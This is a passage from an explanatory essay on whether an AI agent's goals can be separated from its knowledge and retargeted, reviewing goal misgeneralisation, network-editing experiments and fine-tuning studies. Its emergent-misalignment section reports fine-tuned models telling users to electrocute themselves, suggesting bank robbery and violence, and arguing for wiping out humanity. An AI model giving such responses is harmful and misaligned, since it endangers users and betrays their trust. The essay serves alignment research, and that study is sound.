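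Readers of the post disagreed about how strong these reasons are. Thane Ruthenis added that agents in the real world constantly meet new situations, for which they can't have memorised a response, and Wentworth accepted this as an important reason. Ivan Vendrov rejected the argument from compactness. He argued that if training strongly favoured compact solutions, people should be able to shrink a language model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice they managed a factor of about 2 before performance collapsed. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a factor of 2 is already a lot, because it leaves half the weights free.

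Vendrov found the argument from subproblems stronger, but only for recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly. The *Sokoban* network is recurrent and reuses the same kernels to extend every path. A transformer, the usual design for language models, runs each layer once per pass, but it can still repeat a computation by writing out its reasoning and reading it back.

### Heuristics that suit only one goal

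In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind doubts that the systems people worry about will use a retargetable search. He considers it a very specific guess about how intelligence works and thinks the evidence for it is weak. He also argues that search takes a lot of computation. A model that can perform $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the intelligence lies in the process that generates those plans. If training for one goal shaped that process, changing the rule that chooses between the plans may achieve little.

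Wentworth replied that efficient search doesn't work by listing plans. A standard method called A* search, for example, uses a heuristic, a rule of thumb that directs the search towards promising options. When A* looks for a route, it examines next whichever place $n$ has the lowest value of

$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps it takes to get to $n$ and $h(n)$ is the heuristic's estimate of how many remain. Shah's answer was that the heuristic can be specific to the goal, in which case anyone who changes the goal must change the heuristic too.

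Suppose a corridor has 21 rooms. The agent starts in the middle, with the kitchen ten rooms to its right and the laundry ten rooms to its left. Training to reach the kitchen has given it a stored estimate of each room's distance from the kitchen. Every room on the right then has $f=10$, where $f$ is the distance from the start plus the stored estimate, while the first room on the left has $f=1+11=12$. If someone changes the destination to the laundry but leaves the stored estimates alone, the search examines all ten rooms on the right before any on the left. An agent with time to examine only 11 rooms, including the one it starts in, would never find the laundry, although 11 would be just enough with correct estimates.

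Wentworth replies that a general planner can produce new heuristics when it needs them, for example by ignoring some of a problem's constraints and solving the easier version. If we ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest route to any point is a straight line, so straight-line distance can guide a search to any destination. He also expects heuristics to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, a busy person should start by checking their calendar when planning either a holiday or a meeting.

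Shah then described two kinds of system. In the first, the whole network is a single search for a single goal, and he saw no reason why training would keep its heuristics general. In the second, the network calls a search routine whenever it needs one, with a new goal each time. Wentworth had the second kind in mind, but its difficulty is that some other part of the system must choose those goals. Wentworth answered that people should change only the "outermost call", the search whose goal isn't a step towards anything else, and let it set its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a trained system could be built like this and saw no strong reason for retargeting to fail if it were. He still expected real systems to be more closely fitted to their training, with search playing a smaller role.

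Shah doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought it was basically possible, because people often take on arbitrary jobs and work out how to do them. But he added that most people act mainly on stored habits, and that a person whose planning served one fixed target would be very unlike a normal human.

Another alignment researcher, Mark Xu, illustrated the point about heuristics with the chess engine Stockfish. Its search could in principle pursue any goal, such as maximising the largest number of pawns it has at any one time. But its rules for judging who is winning wouldn't help with that goal, and someone would have to recompute its tables of solved endgames. Xu expects specialised heuristics to multiply a system's speed, so a retargeted system might be hopelessly uncompetitive. One reply was that systems this specialised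 aren't the general ones that pose most of the risk. Another was that an inefficient system with the right goal might be good enough if competition is mild. Xu thought that even moderate competition would matter, since people, who are general-purpose planners, still find some goals much harder to pursue than others.

The MuZero results support Shah and Xu, at least for agents trained on one reward. MuZero's search procedure would accept any reward, but in Lunar Lander the search failed without the policy head, which training had fitted to the original reward. Heuristics that suit only one goal are less useful to an agent trained on many. The disagreement is therefore partly about how varied the training of powerful systems will be.

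### Finding the right concept

Even a fully general search needs a goal in a form it can use. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* (2024), a progress report on a small experiment, distinguishes finding where an agent stores its goal from knowing what to write there. Suppose a digital thermostat stores the target temperature minus the room temperature in a memory cell. If the room is at 60 degrees and the target is 70, the cell contains 10. An engineer who finds this cell and writes 75 into it, hoping to set the target to 75 degrees, will make the heater run as if the room were 75 degrees too cold.

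Wentworth expects changing the goal to be more like writing it in the system's own conceptual language than picking a concept from a list. He guesses that "what the user intends" will be easier to express than "human values", but thinks researchers will have to find out by experiment.

The concept may also be less precise than engineers need, because a network's concepts, like MuZero's model, may ignore differences that didn't matter in training. Suppose that in a delivery robot's training, customers always wanted the parcels they signed for. One internal concept could cover both wanting a parcel and signing for it. If engineers aimed the robot's search at this concept, the robot would behave well until someone signed for a parcel by mistake. If the robot later learned to distinguish the two, the original edit wouldn't determine which one it should pursue. So even a goal that is stored separately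 can depend on the system's knowledge for its meaning.

Shah prefers methods that still help when researchers understand only part of a network. In debate, for instance, one AI system criticises another's answers, and a partial reading of its opponent's activations could be enough to expose a dangerous plan. Retargeting, by contrast, requires identifying the complete concept. Wentworth nevertheless still aims to retarget the search. In *The Plan* (2025), he wants to first resolve basic confusions about agency and abstraction, use the results to read networks reliably, and then look through an AI's concepts for a good target.

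### Goal misgeneralisation

Researchers can also easily misjudge what an agent already pursues. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

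They call this goal misgeneralisation: an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that loses its skills, perhaps by getting stuck on the first obstacle, has a different problem. To make the distinction exact, Langosco and colleagues ask whether the agent's path $\tau$ looks more like the work of something with a goal or of a mere device. They calculate

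$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

where $\eta(R)$ is how likely the reward function $R$ was to be the agent's goal before anyone saw the path, and $p(\tau\mid R)$ is how likely an agent with that goal is to take the path. They make a similar calculation, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, for policies that have no goal. An agent misgeneralises if it earns little of the intended reward and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger on average. In a small grid world, this test gave a 99.99% chance of being goal-directed to a policy that went to the place where its target used to be, and about 7% to one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation is impractical in complicated environments, and it depends on which goals the observer considers plausible beforehand.

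Other agents made different mistakes. One learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Another earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It sometimes tried to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the corner of the screen.

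These agents show that competence can carry over to a new environment when the intended goal does not. This is a much weaker kind of separability than having a separate world model and objective. A rule like "move right and jump over whatever is in the way" would explain most of what the CoinRun agent does, and that rule contains no goal that could be replaced. Langosco and colleagues also note that such an agent might not recognise the coin when it is somewhere else, which would be a gap in its knowledge rather than a fault in its goal.

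The two parts of the CoinRun agent also learned different wrong goals. It was an actor-critic agent, in which a critic learns to predict reward and training uses those predictions to improve an actor, which chooses the moves. The critic gave high values to positions near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases, leaving the area the critic valued most. The actor had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value the wall. Inferring the agent's goal from the critic would therefore give the wrong answer, and correcting the critic after training wouldn't change the actor's moves.

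More varied training helps. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. But further training on a new goal doesn't necessarily remove the old one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. They gave every agent 276 choices between pairs of objects, including some with colours and shapes that none of the agents had trained on.

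The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. If each object is given a score for each agent, the difference between two scores predicts which object that agent will choose more often in about 90% of pairs not used to fit the scores. After training on a second goal, agents still favoured features of their first. A feature that both goals shared became more attractive and made it harder for the agent to learn to value anything new. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a black cross would tend to value crosses more and black less than an agent whose first goal shared no feature with the second. Brown and Young could predict many of these preferences from the agent's training history alone. The scores let us recover an agent's preferences from its behaviour, but they don't show that the network stores a score for each object.

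### What an edit can change

An edit that sends an agent somewhere new may have changed its knowledge, its habits or its objective. Suppose an agent in the two-room world goes left because room A has cheese, while room B, on the right, has a heater. An edit could make the agent go right by making the network represent cheese in room B, by strengthening a habit of turning right, or by replacing the goal of finding cheese with the goal of finding warmth.

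We can distinguish them by changing the world after the edit. In one test, we move the heater to room A. In another, we leave the heater in room B but lock the right-hand door, so the only way to B is a detour that starts on the left.

| Edit | First turn if the heater moves to A | First turn if B needs a detour |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the perceived cheese to B | Right | Left |
| Strengthens the habit of turning right | Right | Right, into the locked door |
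| Makes warmth the goal | Left | Left |

The table assumes that the agent can plan a detour and recognise warmth. If it can't, a new objective may look like a habit.

### Moving the cheese inside a network

The best-known attempt to retarget a trained agent used one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, a mouse looking for cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right of the maze. When Mini, Grietzer and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023).

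The mouse's choice between the cheese and the corner was partly predictable. In about 5,000 mazes, always guessing "cheese" at the square where the two routes separated was right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model reached 82.4% by using the distances to the cheese from the corner and from that square, each measured both in steps and in a straight line. Even when the number of steps was the same, the mouse was more attracted to cheese that was closer in a straight line, including cheese behind a wall, which wouldn't be true of a planner that counted only steps.

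About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds roughly to the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 with high activations near the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these 11 channels with activations from other mazes. This changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the position of the cheese, along with a little other information.

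To redirect the mouse, the researchers chose a square in the maze and set the activation at the corresponding point in one of these channels to a high value. This changed only one of the network's 32,768 activations at this stage, but it often sent the mouse to that part of the maze. It didn't work for some squares, especially those far from the usual route to the top-right corner.

Mini and colleagues measured this by calculating how likely the mouse was to take the direct path to each square they targeted. Longer paths have more steps that can go wrong, so they scored each path by the geometric mean of its step probabilities. A path with two steps, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, scores $\sqrt{0.9\times0.4}=0.6$. They removed the cheese from the mazes and averaged the scores over every square the mouse could reach. In 13-by-13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average of 0.647, and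 editing all 11 gave 0.695. These averages aren't success rates, since a ten-step path with a probability of 0.647 at each step has only about a 1.3% chance of being followed exactly, and a mouse that strays can still reach the square later.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese outside the 11 channels. Information stored in several places is harder to replace completely.

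Mini and colleagues describe these channels as retargetable representations of a goal. The channels are certainly part of how the network pursues cheese, but editing them seems to change where the network registers the cheese, not what it seeks. The effect is similar to moving the cheese, but weaker. The mouse also finds its way through different mazes to different squares, which a stronger habit of turning in one direction wouldn't explain. The experiment didn't give the mouse a goal unrelated to cheese, such as finding the longest dead end, and the mouse was still attracted to the top-right corner.

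*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes a similar effect in an agent that receives its goal as an input. Without changing the agent's goal, the researchers altered the network's representation of one patch of a four-room map to match its representation of the goal. The agent often detoured through this patch, even when it went on to reach the real goal.

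### Grafting weights in Craftax

A maze agent may be too simple to need a general planner. *Searching for Goals* (2025), which also appeared as *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, therefore used Craftax, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft. The agent has to survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools, and many tasks depend on others. For example, it needs wood to build a crafting table and a table to make a pickaxe. A planner that accepts different subgoals should be more useful here than in a maze. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps without an explicit world model.

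The study first looked for goals in the agent's activations. It trained linear probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next items it would gather and craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation, which can be enough to predict what the agent will do. For example, a player with no wood who is standing beside a tree will probably gather wood next. Adding the patterns found by the probes to the agent's activations did not make it pursue other goals. These results count against simple, linear representations of those four things, but the agent could still represent goals in another form or over a longer period.

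Changing the weights worked better. The study trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, making torches or placing stone on water, while penalising large changes to the weights. It then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy's performance on the new reward.

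These weights have some of the properties we would expect of a goal component. When five copies of the agent trained on the same reward in different randomly generated worlds, many of the weights that changed most were the same. Weights chosen at random for each copy would have had practically none in common. Grafting the weights for two rewards at once usually produced an agent that pursued both. But the weights for different rewards also overlapped a lot, especially for similar rewards like hunting zombies and hunting skeletons. Some of the overlap may come from weights that change easily whatever the reward, since all the copies began from the same agent.

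The study presents these results as evidence of goal-specific reflexes. It found different sets of weights for different goals, and no common slot that could hold any goal. Nearly all the new rewards were for things already useful in the ordinary game, so the agent probably had the necessary skills. Training it to gather coal may just have strengthened its habit of turning towards coal when it sees some. The study describes its results as inconclusive, because the weights might instead belong to a system that evaluates actions against several goals.

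The reflex explanation fits the results better, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. A direct test would put coal out of sight, where the agent could reach it only through an unfamiliar sequence of actions. An agent with strengthened reflexes should do little better than before, while an agent with a new objective and a general planner should look for the coal. Under either explanation, the new goal came from 50 million steps of training, and the graft only moved the result from one network to another. The small number of weights is also less surprising because the training penalised large changes.

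### Newer attempts

Some recent methods leave the original weights unchanged but still learn the new objective through further training. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) describes a second network that edits the activations of a frozen robot policy as it runs. The second network learns each new behaviour by trial and error, using a reward specific to that behaviour. The original policy supplies the skills, so the new objective is separate from most of the old knowledge. But the second network has to learn which edits work in which situations, and what it learns combines the new goal with knowledge of the old policy. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) instead turns numerical scores for actions or whole episodes into a vector that people can add to a network's activations and later remove. This is closer to giving an agent a reward function, although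 the scores still have to indicate which changes in behaviour would raise the reward.

It is easier to intervene in robots that follow written instructions. In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) studied π0.5, the instruction-following network that struggled with the word "lift", using a version fine-tuned for simulated tasks. In one scene, one bowl stood on a stove and another on a wooden cabinet, and the instruction was to pick up the bowl on the stove. They left the instruction unchanged but edited the network's activations for the word "stove" to resemble those for "wooden cabinet".

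They did this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Swapping the features for this one word in the network's first layer made the robot complete the other task in all 20 trials, while swapping in random features never did. The effect varied with the scene and the kind of autoencoder, and with one kind, random features sometimes worked as well as the chosen ones. A simpler method, adding twice the average difference between the activations for the two words, worked in 8 to 10 out of 10 trials.

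The robot often ignores its instructions. In one set of tasks, it succeeded in 61 of 100 trials with no instruction, so the researchers used only scenes where it rarely succeeded without one.

Their most useful result on separability is how deep into the network the edits worked. The part of the network that reads the instruction and the camera images has 18 layers, numbered 0 to 17. Replacing the activations for the goal word could redirect the robot up to layer 6 when the word gave a location, but only up to layer 2 when it named an object. Also replacing the activations for the rest of the instruction and for the camera images made the edits work up to layer 13. The images were the same under both instructions, so any difference in their activations came from the instruction. The goal therefore seems to enter the network as a separate word and then spread into its representation of the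 scene, which would make it more separable in the early layers than in the later ones.

The edit changes the objective more clearly than the maze edit did, since the robot now carries out a different instruction. But the network had already learned to carry out that instruction, and changing the text would have replaced the goal just as well.

*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* describes a small agent trained in a grid with a blue key, a purple key and a third key of another colour. The main reward switched repeatedly between the blue and purple keys. After some early practice, the agent could relearn either goal within a single short phase of training, much faster than on its first attempts. This suggests that it kept skills useful for both goals, but each switch still required training and could have changed parts throughout the network.

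The plan was then to find the part of the agent that holds its goal and edit it so that the agent would fetch a yellow key, which had never been its main target. If the agent found yellow keys wherever they were, without further training, that would be hard to explain as a misplaced target or a strengthened habit. The 2024 progress report covers only the training, and the edit had not yet been made.

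## Goals and knowledge in language models

Users can change a language model's goal by changing the prompt, the text it reads before it responds. But training also gives the model dispositions, such as politeness or a reluctance to help with burglary, that affect its responses to many prompts. These dispositions are stored in the weights, so users can't delete them by editing the prompt.

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any document but doesn't reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning then uses example responses or rewards to adjust the weights so that the model behaves like an assistant. It is only partly right to say that pre-training supplies the knowledge and fine-tuning supplies the aims.

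### A goal written in the prompt

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on mazes ranging from 7-by-7 to 15-by-15 squares. They gave the model a text map that always showed the whole maze and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and in those with more walls. Rotating a maze, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model's skill didn't depend on where the goal was.

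In another set of mazes, a locked door blocked the route and the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. In these mazes, 97.2% of the model's moves were optimal, but 75% of the rest took it towards the key. A third set had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in identical mazes without a key.

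Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. If so, replacing the prompted goal doesn't replace everything the model pursues. But the prompt also explained what the key was, and the model may have treated this as a hint that the key mattered. Giving the same explanation for an object that rarely matters in games, such as a spoon, would help distinguish the two possibilities.

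The researchers also trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. For each square, a probe predicted whether it contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. In 11-by-11 mazes, a small neural network used as a probe correctly classified 75.7% of squares, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The reconstructed maps were blurry. The neural network probe identified the goal square in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on the size of the maze, but it often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its top prediction for the goal was less than two steps from the true position on average, even in the largest mazes. It was much less accurate at identifying walls.

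GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it chooses a move, and its activations seem to shift from encoding the maze to encoding the next move. The accuracy of the map reconstructed by probes fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it, while the accuracy of a probe that predicted the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Longer plans were easier to decode before the reasoning than after it, but even before it the probe predicted the next five moves correctly only 7.3% of the time.

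The reconstructed map helps to explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one. Some of this agreement is probably chance, because two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal. Still, the agreement is evidence that some mistakes come from an inaccurate map of the maze rather than from weak pursuit of the goal. An observer can't tell these causes apart from behaviour alone, as with the robot that keeps walking into a wall.

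However, as with the target channels in the *Sokoban* network, finding the goal's location in the activations doesn't show what makes the model go there. "Goal" in this experiment is just the name of a kind of square. If the model were prompted to avoid that square, it would still need to represent the square's location, and the same probe could probably find it.

To isolate the pursuit of the goal, researchers could keep the maze the same and change the instruction from "go to the goal square" to "avoid the goal square". They could then look for activations that depend on the instruction but not on the layout. Editing those activations should make the model approach or avoid the square, wherever the square is.

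Arghal and colleagues made preliminary edits of a different kind, replacing activations with those from a maze where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they edited every layer at once, either at the tokens of the map or just before the model output its move. Editing a single layer at the kind of token where the probes had read the map had no effect. So although probes can recover the map from those activations, the model may not use that copy to choose its moves.

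### Neurons that predict success

An internal signal of how well things are going might seem closer to a desire than a map does. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether the model would solve a problem. After removing the probe's least important inputs, they found that fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer (the entries in the list of numbers it outputs) predicted success about as well as all of them, even before the model began its answer. They call these value neurons. They also found a small set of "dopamine neurons", which track changes in the chance of success. In their examples, these neurons became more active when the model found a crucial step and less active when it made an error.

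To test whether the model needs its value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them in one layer to zero.

| Test | Type | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Recalling facts | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Recalling facts | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons left the MATH500 score at 77.0%. The value neurons therefore matter for reasoning but hardly at all for recalling facts.

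But a prediction of success is a value function, not an objective. Students can predict whether they will pass an exam without caring about the result. The prediction would serve as an objective if something chose actions to raise it. Xu and colleagues do this by using the dopamine neurons to guide a search through possible reasoning steps. The search favours steps that produce a high signal, but this doesn't show that the model favours those steps without the search.

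Reasoning might also suffer because the model uses the signal to notice when it has gone wrong, or because the same neurons carry other information that it needs for any long calculation. Xu and colleagues warn that their results are preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. Researchers could also test the signal by asking the model for convincing wrong answers. The signal would be tracking the model's ability if it still predicted whether the model could solve the problem, or success at the goal in the prompt if it began to predict whether the wrong answer would be convincing.

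### Combining one model's knowledge with another's fine-tuning

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, tested directly what each stage of training contributes. Their method, emulated fine-tuning, combines the pre-training of a large model with the fine-tuning of a small one. If $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is a possible next token, the combined model chooses $y$ with probability

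$$\pi(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi^{\text{large}}_{\text{base}}(y|x)\;\frac{\pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{tuned}}(y|x)}{\pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{base}}(y|x)}$$

The fraction measures how much fine-tuning made the small model favour that token. The symbol $\propto$ means we rescale the results to add up to 1.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A base model may not understand that the user wants a place and not a date. With invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

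| Answer | Large base model | Small base model | Small tuned model | Fraction | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (correct) | 30% | 20% | 45% | 2.25 | 67.5% |
| Another city | 10% | 20% | 45% | 2.25 | 22.5% |
| 1955 | 60% | 60% | 10% | 0.17 | 10% |

The small tuned model has learned to answer with a city but can't reliably pick the right one. The large base model is better at telling the right city from other cities, but it usually gives the year instead. The combined model usually gives the right city.

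The method has a basis in reinforcement learning. Suppose fine-tuning maximises a reward $r(x,y)$ for each response, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, where $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best possible policy is then

$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this gives

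$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect which response is best. Together, the two models therefore give us a reward function that we can apply to a third model.

We can do this rearrangement whatever fine-tuning has taught the model, much as Armstrong and Mindermann could fit a reward function to any policy, so the resulting reward may not be the network's objective. If fine-tuning had taught the small model that Ma was born in Tokyo, the formula would represent this false belief as a reward for answering "Tokyo". The formula separates two stages of training, and only experiments can show how closely these correspond to knowledge and aims.

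Mitchell and colleagues tested three families of models on everyday requests and on questions about science, history and daily life. They used GPT-4 to judge the responses. Replacing a small fine-tuned model with a large one improved factual accuracy, and adding the small model's fine-tuning to a large base model achieved nearly 70% of that improvement. Adding a large model's fine-tuning to a small base model mainly improved helpfulness.

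These results support only a rough separation between the effects of the two stages, because the larger base model also made responses somewhat more helpful. GPT-4 was also an imperfect judge. In a check of 100 responses, it agreed with human raters only 61% of the time about whether a response contained a factual error, although closer examination of a sample of their disagreements usually favoured GPT-4.

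The method also makes the objective adjustable. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned one small model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then combined their rewards:

$$r_\lambda=\lambda\,r_{\text{helpful}}+(1-\lambda)\,r_{\text{harmless}}$$

Changing $\lambda$ moved the responses smoothly between the two aims without further training. The objective can therefore be replaced, but only within a range prepared by earlier training, as with the stored policies of a successor-feature agent. The objective is also separate from the large base model, but it still contains knowledge. Calculating each reward takes two networks with 7 billion weights each, because judging whether a response is helpful requires understanding the request.

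### How many weights fine-tuning changes

If fine-tuning mainly changes a model's aims, we might find those aims in the weights it changes. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Across ten models and seven training methods, between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same (to within 0.00001). Fine-tuning on example responses left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

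In two experiments, the researchers repeated the reinforcement learning but allowed only the small set of weights that had changed the first time to change again. This produced almost exactly the same model, which performed at least as well as the original on average. Similarly, in Craftax, copying a small share of an agent's weights was enough to transfer a new goal.

But the changed weights are spread across nearly all the network's weight matrices in similar proportions, so they don't form a distinct component. Even a small share can be a lot of weights. In one model with 70 billion weights, the 4.8% that changed amounted to more than 3 billion.

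The changed weights don't necessarily contain only aims, either. Several of these models were learning to solve mathematical problems, so reinforcement learning probably improved their skills too. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the small number of changed weights mainly to the model training on text similar to what it already produces, which would be the case whether it was learning an aim or a skill. A designer who wanted to confine an aim to particular weights would need a method such as gradient routing.

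### Emergent misalignment

Even if fine-tuning mostly changes aims, it may not change them one at a time. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious responses to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

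According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the misalignment didn't appear in control experiments where the training code was secure, or where it was insecure but the conversation presented it as educational. The educational examples also taught the model to write insecure code, so this skill alone doesn't explain the misalignment. The main difference is that the assistant in the original examples gives flawed code to someone who hasn't asked for it, while in the educational examples it does what the user wants.

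In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that it wasn't specific to code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect responses in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Incorrect responses in every field caused broad misalignment, while correct responses to the same questions did not. When a user needed money, one model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

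Reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect responses had a similar effect. A reward is a single number, so it gives the model much less information than a full example does. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that training strengthens something the model already represents.

They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Perales Valdes and Garg used to edit a robot's instructions. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that strongly influenced misalignment. The most important was active in text about morally questionable characters, and they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations made them less misaligned. Some reasoning models trained to give bad responses described themselves as having a "bad boy" persona.

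On this explanation, the model has learned to imitate many kinds of people, and fine-tuning on bad advice makes it act more like the kind of person who would give such advice. If so, part of the model's disposition could be recovered and edited. But a persona is a mixture of aims, habits and ways of speaking, so strengthening it is much less precise than giving the model a chosen goal.

### Is there a general direction for misalignment?

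*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues against the persona explanation. The researchers used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how similar 822 test prompts were to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model's responses tended to be more malicious when the prompts were more similar to that data. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the correlation between a prompt's distance from the data and the malice of the response averaged −0.73. That figure probably overstates how well distance predicts any single response, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the best layer for each combination. But the pattern appeared in many layers, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activations before fine-tuning could predict how aligned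 the responses would be afterwards.

Misalignment depends on the form of the training data as well as its content. When Li and colleagues rewrote examples in a different format, such as by turning medical advice into code, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%.

They also tested whether misalignment has the same direction in a model's activations regardless of how it arose. In one model, the directions produced by bad medical and financial advice were similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. The directions produced by bad medical advice and insecure code were essentially unrelated, with an average similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. An edit developed to correct a model trained on one dataset could therefore make a model trained on another worse.

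When Li and colleagues used a prompt rather than fine-tuning to make a model act maliciously, its behaviour didn't depend on how similar the question was to the fine-tuning data. They conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a change of persona. This doesn't quite follow, because fine-tuning might strengthen a persona mainly in situations that resemble the training data. But their results make it unlikely that every misaligned model has the same switch between good and bad behaviour.

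Misalignment may also be harder to reverse than it appears. Wang and colleagues removed it from a model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples. In *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a different model seemed to recover after only 40 examples and then resisted further attempts to misalign it. But the safe responses in its training data were much longer than the harmful ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. They studied only one model, but the result shows that a superficial difference in the data can produce what looks like a lasting change in a model's aims.

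### Measuring knowledge and conduct together

A fine-tuned model might behave badly because its aims have changed or because training has damaged its abilities. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured bad behaviour and abilities before and after the same fine-tuning. They trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets, giving 104 combinations. They tested each combination for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, using questions outside the subject of its training. They measured abilities with tests of science knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

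If a model shows some bad behaviour at rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, they calculate the change as

$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

This is the share of the possible increase that happened. For example, a rise from 10% to 28% gives $\Delta=0.18/0.9=0.2$. Some of the results, averaged over the 13 datasets, are:

| Model | Change in bad behaviour ($\Delta$) | Change in ability scores | Change in share of coherent responses |
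|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 points | −23.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 points | −11.1 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 points | −16.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 points | −12.9 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 points | −0.9 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 points | −0.1 points |

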